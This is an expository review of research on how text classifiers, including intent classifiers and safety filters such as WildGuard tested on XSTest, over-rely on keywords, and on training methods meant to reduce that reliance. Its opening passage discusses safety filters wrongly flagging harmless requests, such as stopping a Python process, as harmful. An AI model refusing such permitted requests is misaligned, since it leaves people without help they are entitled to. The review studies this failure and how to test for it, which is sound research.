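When a safety filter has only two classes, a tester doesn't have to choose a target. A filter that mislabels a safe request can only label it harmful, so the target-hit rate equals the error rate and adds no information. This makes a neutral-word control even more important.

The correct label is usually easier to verify. A reader who knows what a Python process is will see that stopping one is harmless, whereas people can disagree about whether a request concerns a late card or a stolen one. Some cases are still borderline. *XSTest* accepts that a developer might want a model to refuse some safe questions about privacy, even those about fictional characters, if this makes it more reliable on unsafe ones. Whether to answer such a question depends on policy as well as on what the words mean.

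XSTest uses handwritten prompts, which avoids the unwanted changes that GPT-4o can make when it edits a sentence. But a prompt written from scratch has no original version to compare it with. If a filter flags the question about a Python process, the cause could be "kill", the technical subject or the phrasing. Changing "kill" to "stop" and running the filter again would help separate these causes, as removing the attack words did in the test by Li and colleagues.

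People who write prompts by hand also choose words that sound alarming to them, so they are unlikely to think of "Create", which is a keyword for harm in WildGuard's training data. Many safe prompts in XSTest are questions, which are associated with safety in that training data, so WildGuard's good result on XSTest doesn't show that it ignores keywords. A better test would also include harmless commands that begin with "Write" or "Create", and would take its other words from the filter's own training data, as the central study did for intents.

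## Which training methods reduce the loss, and do they reduce the reliance?

A training method that makes a classifier better at recognising intents in general will usually raise its accuracy on keyword-edited sentences too, even if the classifier relies on keywords as much as before. Higher accuracy on those sentences is therefore weak evidence that the method has reduced the reliance.

### Training on word scores

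*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* uses explanation-guided training. For each training sentence, the model gets the correct label and a reference score for every word. Training pushes it to predict the label and also to have attribution scores that match the reference. For one sentence, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log p + β × Σ(reference score − model's own score)²

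where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and β sets how much the word scores matter. The paper uses β = 1. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The model's own scores come from integrated gradients, and the paper normalizes both sets of scores before comparing them.

Suppose the reference scores for "Check my alarm" are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the model's scores are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and p is 0.8. The loss is 0.22 + 0.32 = 0.54. Shifting some of the model's score from "alarm" to "check" would lower the loss even if p stayed the same.

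CAP-Hybrid, the paper's final method, merges three sets of reference scores. The CAP and LIME scores come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The integrated gradients come from a RoBERTa that has already had ordinary training, and a new RoBERTa then learns from the merged scores. The paper merges them by taking either the mean or the maximum for each word. With invented scores:

| Word | CAP | LIME | Integrated gradients | Mean | Maximum |
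|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| my | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| alarm | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The mean ranks "alarm" slightly above "check", while the maximum still ranks "check" first. This choice can affect scores on ordinary requests. On HWU64 with five training sentences per intent, CAP-Hybrid scored 79.09% with the maximum and 77.41% with the mean. The score with the mean was lower than the 77.88% for LIME and integrated gradients without CAP.

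The paper reports choosing whichever version did better on validation data. In all twelve cases it lists, the chosen version also had the higher test accuracy, even where the two differed by less than 0.2 points. This could be luck, but if the test results influenced the choice, the merged methods had a small advantage over ordinary training, which had only one version.

### What happened to the accuracy gap

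These are the results for RoBERTa-Base before and after CAP-Hybrid training, with accuracies in percent and gaps in points:

| Training data | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences per intent | HWU64 | 75.56 → 79.09 | 62.36 → 70.63 | 13.20 → 8.46 |
| 5 sentences per intent | Banking77 | 74.04 → 78.63 | 53.82 → 58.05 | 20.22 → 20.58 |
| 5 sentences per intent | CLINC150 | 87.99 → 89.69 | 71.70 → 74.70 | 16.29 → 14.99 |
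| Full training set | Banking77 | 92.63 → 93.51 | 70.29 → 84.97 | 22.34 → 8.54 |

On Banking77 with five sentences per intent, clean and adversarial accuracy both rose by more than four points, and the gap between them did not shrink. The higher adversarial accuracy looks more like a general improvement than the gain in robustness the paper reports. None of the seven tested combinations of word scores narrowed the gap. Integrated gradients alone gave the highest clean accuracy, 79.09%, and the widest gap, 22.52 points.

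With the full training set, clean accuracy rose by less than a point and adversarial accuracy by almost 15, so a general improvement can't explain the result. Oddly, the same method closes most of the gap on a dataset with the full training set and none of it with 385 sentences. One possible reason is that a large training set provides reference scores for many more words in many more contexts. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the contrast is chance, but the 14-point change is probably too large to be mostly noise, while the 1.3-point change on CLINC150 could easily be noise.

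Incorrect labels could account for some of the gain. If the paper kept the original labels and keyword replacement changed the intent of 20% of the edited sentences, a careful reader would score at most 80%. Part of the 84.97% would then come from predicting intents that the sentences no longer express.

The paper also counts the mistakes on ordinary requests that the training corrected, using Banking77 with five sentences per intent. Most of these were confusions between intents with high keyword overlap. This fits the aim of the method, but most of the original errors were also between such intents, so correcting errors at random would give a similar result. The chart would be more informative if it showed the share of errors corrected at each level of overlap and the number of new errors.

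### More reliance on fewer words

Two other measurements in *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* bear more directly on reliance. Both start from a sentence's rationale, the words that supposedly explain the prediction:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the percentage of its confidence that the model loses when the rationale is removed.
- **Sufficiency** is the percentage it loses when only the rationale is left.

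With the full Banking77 training set, CAP-Hybrid raised comprehensiveness from 56.73 to 68.21 and lowered sufficiency from 35.87 to 23.98. The paper treats both changes as improvements, because the explanations now match the model's behavior better. Taken at face value, though, they mean that the predictions depend more on a few words and less on the rest of the sentence. (The model's behavior may have changed less than this suggests, if the scores simply got better at finding the words it already used.)

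A classifier that relies on the right words can still misclassify a sentence that uses one of them in another role. Suppose training doubles the weights of "set" and "check", the two words that distinguish the intents in the invented alarm classifier. "Set an alarm for seven so I can check the oven" now scores 4 for set_alarm and 5 for query_alarm. The wrong intent leads by a full point instead of half a point, even though the word scores have moved in the direction that CAP recommends.

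RoBERTa can do better than this because it reads words in context, and the full-data result suggests that it did. But no part of the loss deals with misplaced keywords. The reference scores apply to ordinary training sentences, where "check" nearly always has its apparent meaning.

### The test and the training use the same scores

CAP scores supplied both the test's keywords and part of the training signal. The scores came from training sentences, so no test sentence leaked into training. But because the same scores determined which words mattered in both training and testing, the trained model may do well on this test and worse on one whose keywords were chosen another way.

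This could bias the results in either direction. Teaching the model that "check" matters for query_alarm could make an injected "check" more misleading, as with the doubled weights above. But the model could also still predict set_alarm correctly if it has been taught that "set" matters for that intent, because injection leaves "set" in the sentence.

The results give some evidence against a large bias towards CAP. These are the adversarial accuracies, in percent, when the reference scores came from a single method:

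| Training data | Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences per intent | HWU64 | 65.80 | 66.96 | 66.31 |
| 5 sentences per intent | Banking77 | 56.57 | 56.96 | 57.24 |
| 5 sentences per intent | CLINC150 | 72.29 | 74.49 | 73.39 |
| Full training set | Banking77 | 77.91 | 75.85 | 78.20 |

With five sentences per intent, LIME beat CAP on two of the three datasets. If sharing scores with the test were a big advantage, CAP should have won clearly on all three. But the differences are about a point or less, so a small advantage is still possible. LIME's scores are also not fully independent of CAP's, since both come from the same Llama model.

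Integrated gradients are computed from RoBERTa itself, without CAP or Llama. Used alone with the full training set, they raised adversarial accuracy by 7.6 points, about half of CAP-Hybrid's gain, so shared scores can't explain that half. The other half of the gain is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report results for LIME and integrated gradients together on the full training set.

The paper does seem to report that combination for five sentences per intent, in an unlabelled row whose clean accuracies match those listed for the combination in an appendix. Adding CAP to the other two raised adversarial accuracy by 4.2 points on HWU64, 0.9 on Banking77 and 1.3 on CLINC150. These gains could come from better reference scores or from the overlap with the test. A second test set with keywords chosen by, say, z-statistics or Gradient L2 scores from RoBERTa would help separate these explanations.

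### Hiding keywords during training

MASKER, the 2020 method by Moon and colleagues, needs no reference scores, only a list of about ten keywords per class. In one of their examples, a classifier with a class for the company Apple should exclude "I ate an apple this morning" from that class but include a sentence about Tim Cook that never names the company.

MASKER adds two terms to the usual loss:

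loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × L_MKR + λ₂ × L_MER

The first, masked keyword reconstruction, hides each keyword in a text with a probability of 50% and makes the model guess the missing words:

L_MKR = −Σ log(probability of the original word)

where the sum covers the hidden keywords. To recover "set" in "___ an alarm for seven", the model has to use the surrounding words, such as "for seven".

The second, masked entropy regularization, hides each of the other words with a probability of 90%, so that little more than the keywords remains. The model should then be unsure:

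L_MER = Σ (1/C) × log((1/C) ÷ p_c)

where C is the number of classes and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, an even prediction costs 0 and a prediction of 90% to 10% costs 0.51. Both λs are small, 0.001 or less.

The second term penalises confidence based on keywords alone, which is close to what a keyword test measures. It may suit long reviews better than requests to an assistant. Hiding "an", "for" and "seven" in "Set an alarm for seven" leaves "set alarm", which any reader would confidently label set_alarm, so training a model to be unsure here would teach it something false.

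Moon and colleagues' main experiments tested whether a classifier can reject texts from classes it never saw in training, and whether it still works on texts from another source. They did not include keyword injection. Rejection was measured by AUROC, the chance that the classifier is more confident about a text from a known class than about one from an unknown class. MASKER raised AUROC from 87.0% to 98.6% for BERT trained on discussion-group posts, with short film reviews as the unknown texts. In a harder test, with a quarter of the 50 Amazon product categories known and the rest unknown, AUROC rose from 80.6% to 85.5% with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

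For the test on other sources, they trained BERT on food reviews and tried it on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The accuracies are in percent:

| Training | Words treated as keywords | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 67.6 | 77.3 |
| Reconstruction only | Random words | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| Confidence penalty only | Random words | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| Reconstruction only | Words with high attention | 75.6 | 79.3 |
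| Confidence penalty only | Words with high attention | 75.8 | 82.1 |
| Both | Words with high attention | 80.0 | 85.6 |

(The paper's text gives 75.6% as the ordinary SST-2 score, apparently taken from the wrong row.)

MASKER improved accuracy by 12 points on SST-2 and 8 on IMDB. But using just one term of its training objective with random words achieved nearly as much, and more than the same term with real keywords. Most of this gain therefore seems to come from hiding words in general. Moon and colleagues say that choosing proper keywords is crucial. The Amazon category test supports this better, since each term did better there with attention keywords than with random words. The random words serve as a control, much as neutral words do in an injection test. Without them, all of the improvement would have looked like a reduction in keyword reliance.

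Simply discouraging a classifier from using keywords can lower its accuracy on texts from the training source. Moon and colleagues compared MASKER with an older method in which a second model learns whatever a keyword-biased model gets wrong. The older method lowered BERT's accuracy on such texts by 2.2 points on SST-2 and 1.7 on food reviews, while MASKER changed both by 0.2 points or less.

### Adding edited sentences

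A more direct approach is to add the awkward sentences to the training data with their correct labels. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people write counterfactual examples by making small edits that changed the correct label. For alarms, a developer could pair the oven sentence, labelled set_alarm, with "Check my alarm for seven", labelled query_alarm. *DeShortcut-Align* does something similar for safety filters.

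*UNMASK* also generates edited sentences but deliberately excludes them from training. It cites Joshi and He (2022), who found that the benefit of counterfactual examples depends on the kind of edit, and warns that edited data can introduce new patterns. For instance, if GPT-4o began every added clause with "so I can", a model could learn to ignore whatever follows that phrase.

The invented classifier shows how narrow the benefit can be. Raising the weight of "set" from 1 to 2 is enough to get both training sentences right. The oven sentence then scores 4 to 3.5 for set_alarm, and "Check my alarm for seven" scores 3.5 to 2 for query_alarm. The classifier would now pass an injection test with "check", but it still only counts words. "I need an alarm for seven to check the oven" lacks the keyword "set", so it scores 3.5 to 2 for query_alarm and is still misclassified.

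### No method wins everywhere

After finding the patterns a classifier uses, *UNMASK* compares several ways to make it use them less. Two of them illustrate different approaches:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer of the classifier. The training examples are balanced so that each pattern appears equally often with every label.
- **Product of experts** trains the classifier together with a simple model that sees only the patterns. The classifier gains little from examples that the simple model already gets right, so it has to learn from the others.

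The paper tried them on two tasks. One was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with a test set called HANS in which shared words are a misleading clue. The other was to detect toxic comments. There the measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups defined by the label and the identity mentioned, such as a religion or race. For BERT, averaged over three training runs, the results in percent were:

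| Method | HANS | Toxic comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| DFR, last layer only | No gain | 71.8 |
| DFR, whole model | 56.8 | 67.0 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Product of experts with reweighted examples | 65.0 | 64.7 |

The best method for sentence pairs was the worst of these four for toxic comments. According to the paper, BERT already separates toxic from harmless comments well internally, so adjusting the last layer is enough, while the misleading patterns in sentence pairs are spread over three labels and need deeper changes. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two tasks. Nobody has compared these methods on intent classification, where 77 or 150 labels would make balanced groups much harder to fill.

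Even the model that scored 65.0% on HANS still relies a lot on word overlap. "The nurse behind the lawyer slept" does not imply "The lawyer slept", although the first sentence contains the second. On pairs like this, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 1.4% to 19.3%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS with no special training, so changing the model helped more than changing the training. On toxic comments, however, ordinary RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT.

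The better choice of patterns also depends on the training method. With DFR, *UNMASK*'s own patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 64.8% for the ten words with the highest PMI, which were all insults. With product of experts, the insults gave 69.3% and *UNMASK*'s patterns 66.0%. In that case, *UNMASK*'s patterns had made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones in all eight identity groups, because it had learned to give less weight to mentions of identity.

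Unlike most studies of training methods, *UNMASK* also measures reliance directly, by repeating its pattern-removal test on the retrained classifiers. The three versions of DFR reduced the shift in BERT's probabilities by 60% to 62%, and product of experts by 52%, with large differences between runs. The paper doesn't specify which task these figures are for. If they are for sentence pairs, the methods that reduced measured reliance most did not give the best accuracy on HANS. Readers also need to consider accuracy because a classifier that reacts less to all changes, including relevant ones, would score well on this measure.

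### Are attribution scores reliable enough to train on?

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, criticise explanation-guided training because attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, can give opposite scores to two nearly identical inputs. A model can then satisfy the training objective on the training examples while still using the unwanted features on inputs very close to them.

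Their starting point is an older method called "right for the right reasons". Someone marks the irrelevant features of each training example, and the loss penalises the model's gradient for those features:

penalty = λ × ‖m ⊙ gradient at x‖²

Here x is the input, m has a 1 for each irrelevant feature and a 0 for each relevant one, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The penalty can fail when a score is saturated, which means it stops rising before the word is fully present. The gradient and the penalty are then both 0, however much the word contributes.

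Their remedy, R4, looks for the largest gradient anywhere near the example:

penalty = λ × max ‖m ⊙ gradient at (x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where ξ is any change up to a chosen size. In the saturated case, a large enough ξ would reach the part of the curve where the score is still rising, and the penalty would no longer be 0. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network. One version of R4 therefore tries random changes and keeps the worst, and another searches for a bad change step by step, as an attacker would. A third version calculates an upper limit, but the team reports no text results for it.

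The one text dataset in their main results consists of film reviews with a planted shortcut. These are the accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over training runs:

| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Right for the right reasons | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| The same with smoothed gradients | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
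| R4, random changes | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| R4, searched changes | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

Ordinary training produced a model that almost always followed the shortcut. R4 did much better than the older method, and smoothing the gradients closed only a little of the gap, so a steadier attribution method doesn't seem to be enough. But the worst-group scores vary a lot between runs, and a planted shortcut is easier to mark than a natural one. In an intent dataset, someone would have to mark "check" as irrelevant in the oven sentence and relevant in "Check my alarm".

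The criticism applies at least partly to CAP-Hybrid, which uses integrated gradients for the model's own scores. Integrated gradients avoid the simple saturation problem, but they can still change a lot when a sentence changes slightly. A keyword test makes much larger changes, so matching the reference scores on the training sentences is weak evidence of what score "check" will get in an unfamiliar clause.

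### What would show less reliance?

A smaller gap on keywords and types of edit not used in training would be convincing evidence of reduced reliance. A tester could withhold half of each class's keywords from the training signal, choosing them by a method other than the one that produced the reference scores, and test only on those. A method that trains on injected sentences should also be tested on replacement, and vice versa.

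The neutral-word control matters here as well. The first row below repeats the invented accuracies used earlier to explain that control, and the other two show how two training methods might change them:

| | Original | Neutral clause | Keyword clause | Total gap | Loss due to keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 84 | 70 | 20 | 14 |
| Method A | 91 | 90 | 76 | 15 | 14 |
| Method B | 90 | 84 | 79 | 11 | 5 |

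Method A raises adversarial accuracy by 6 points and narrows the gap by 5, but only because the classifier handles extra clauses better. Method B reduces the effect of the keywords themselves. If the 5-point loss under Method B rose back to 13 on keywords withheld from training, the method would have reduced reliance only on a particular list of words. The classifier should also still label "Check my alarm for seven" as query_alarm, to show that it isn't just ignoring "check".
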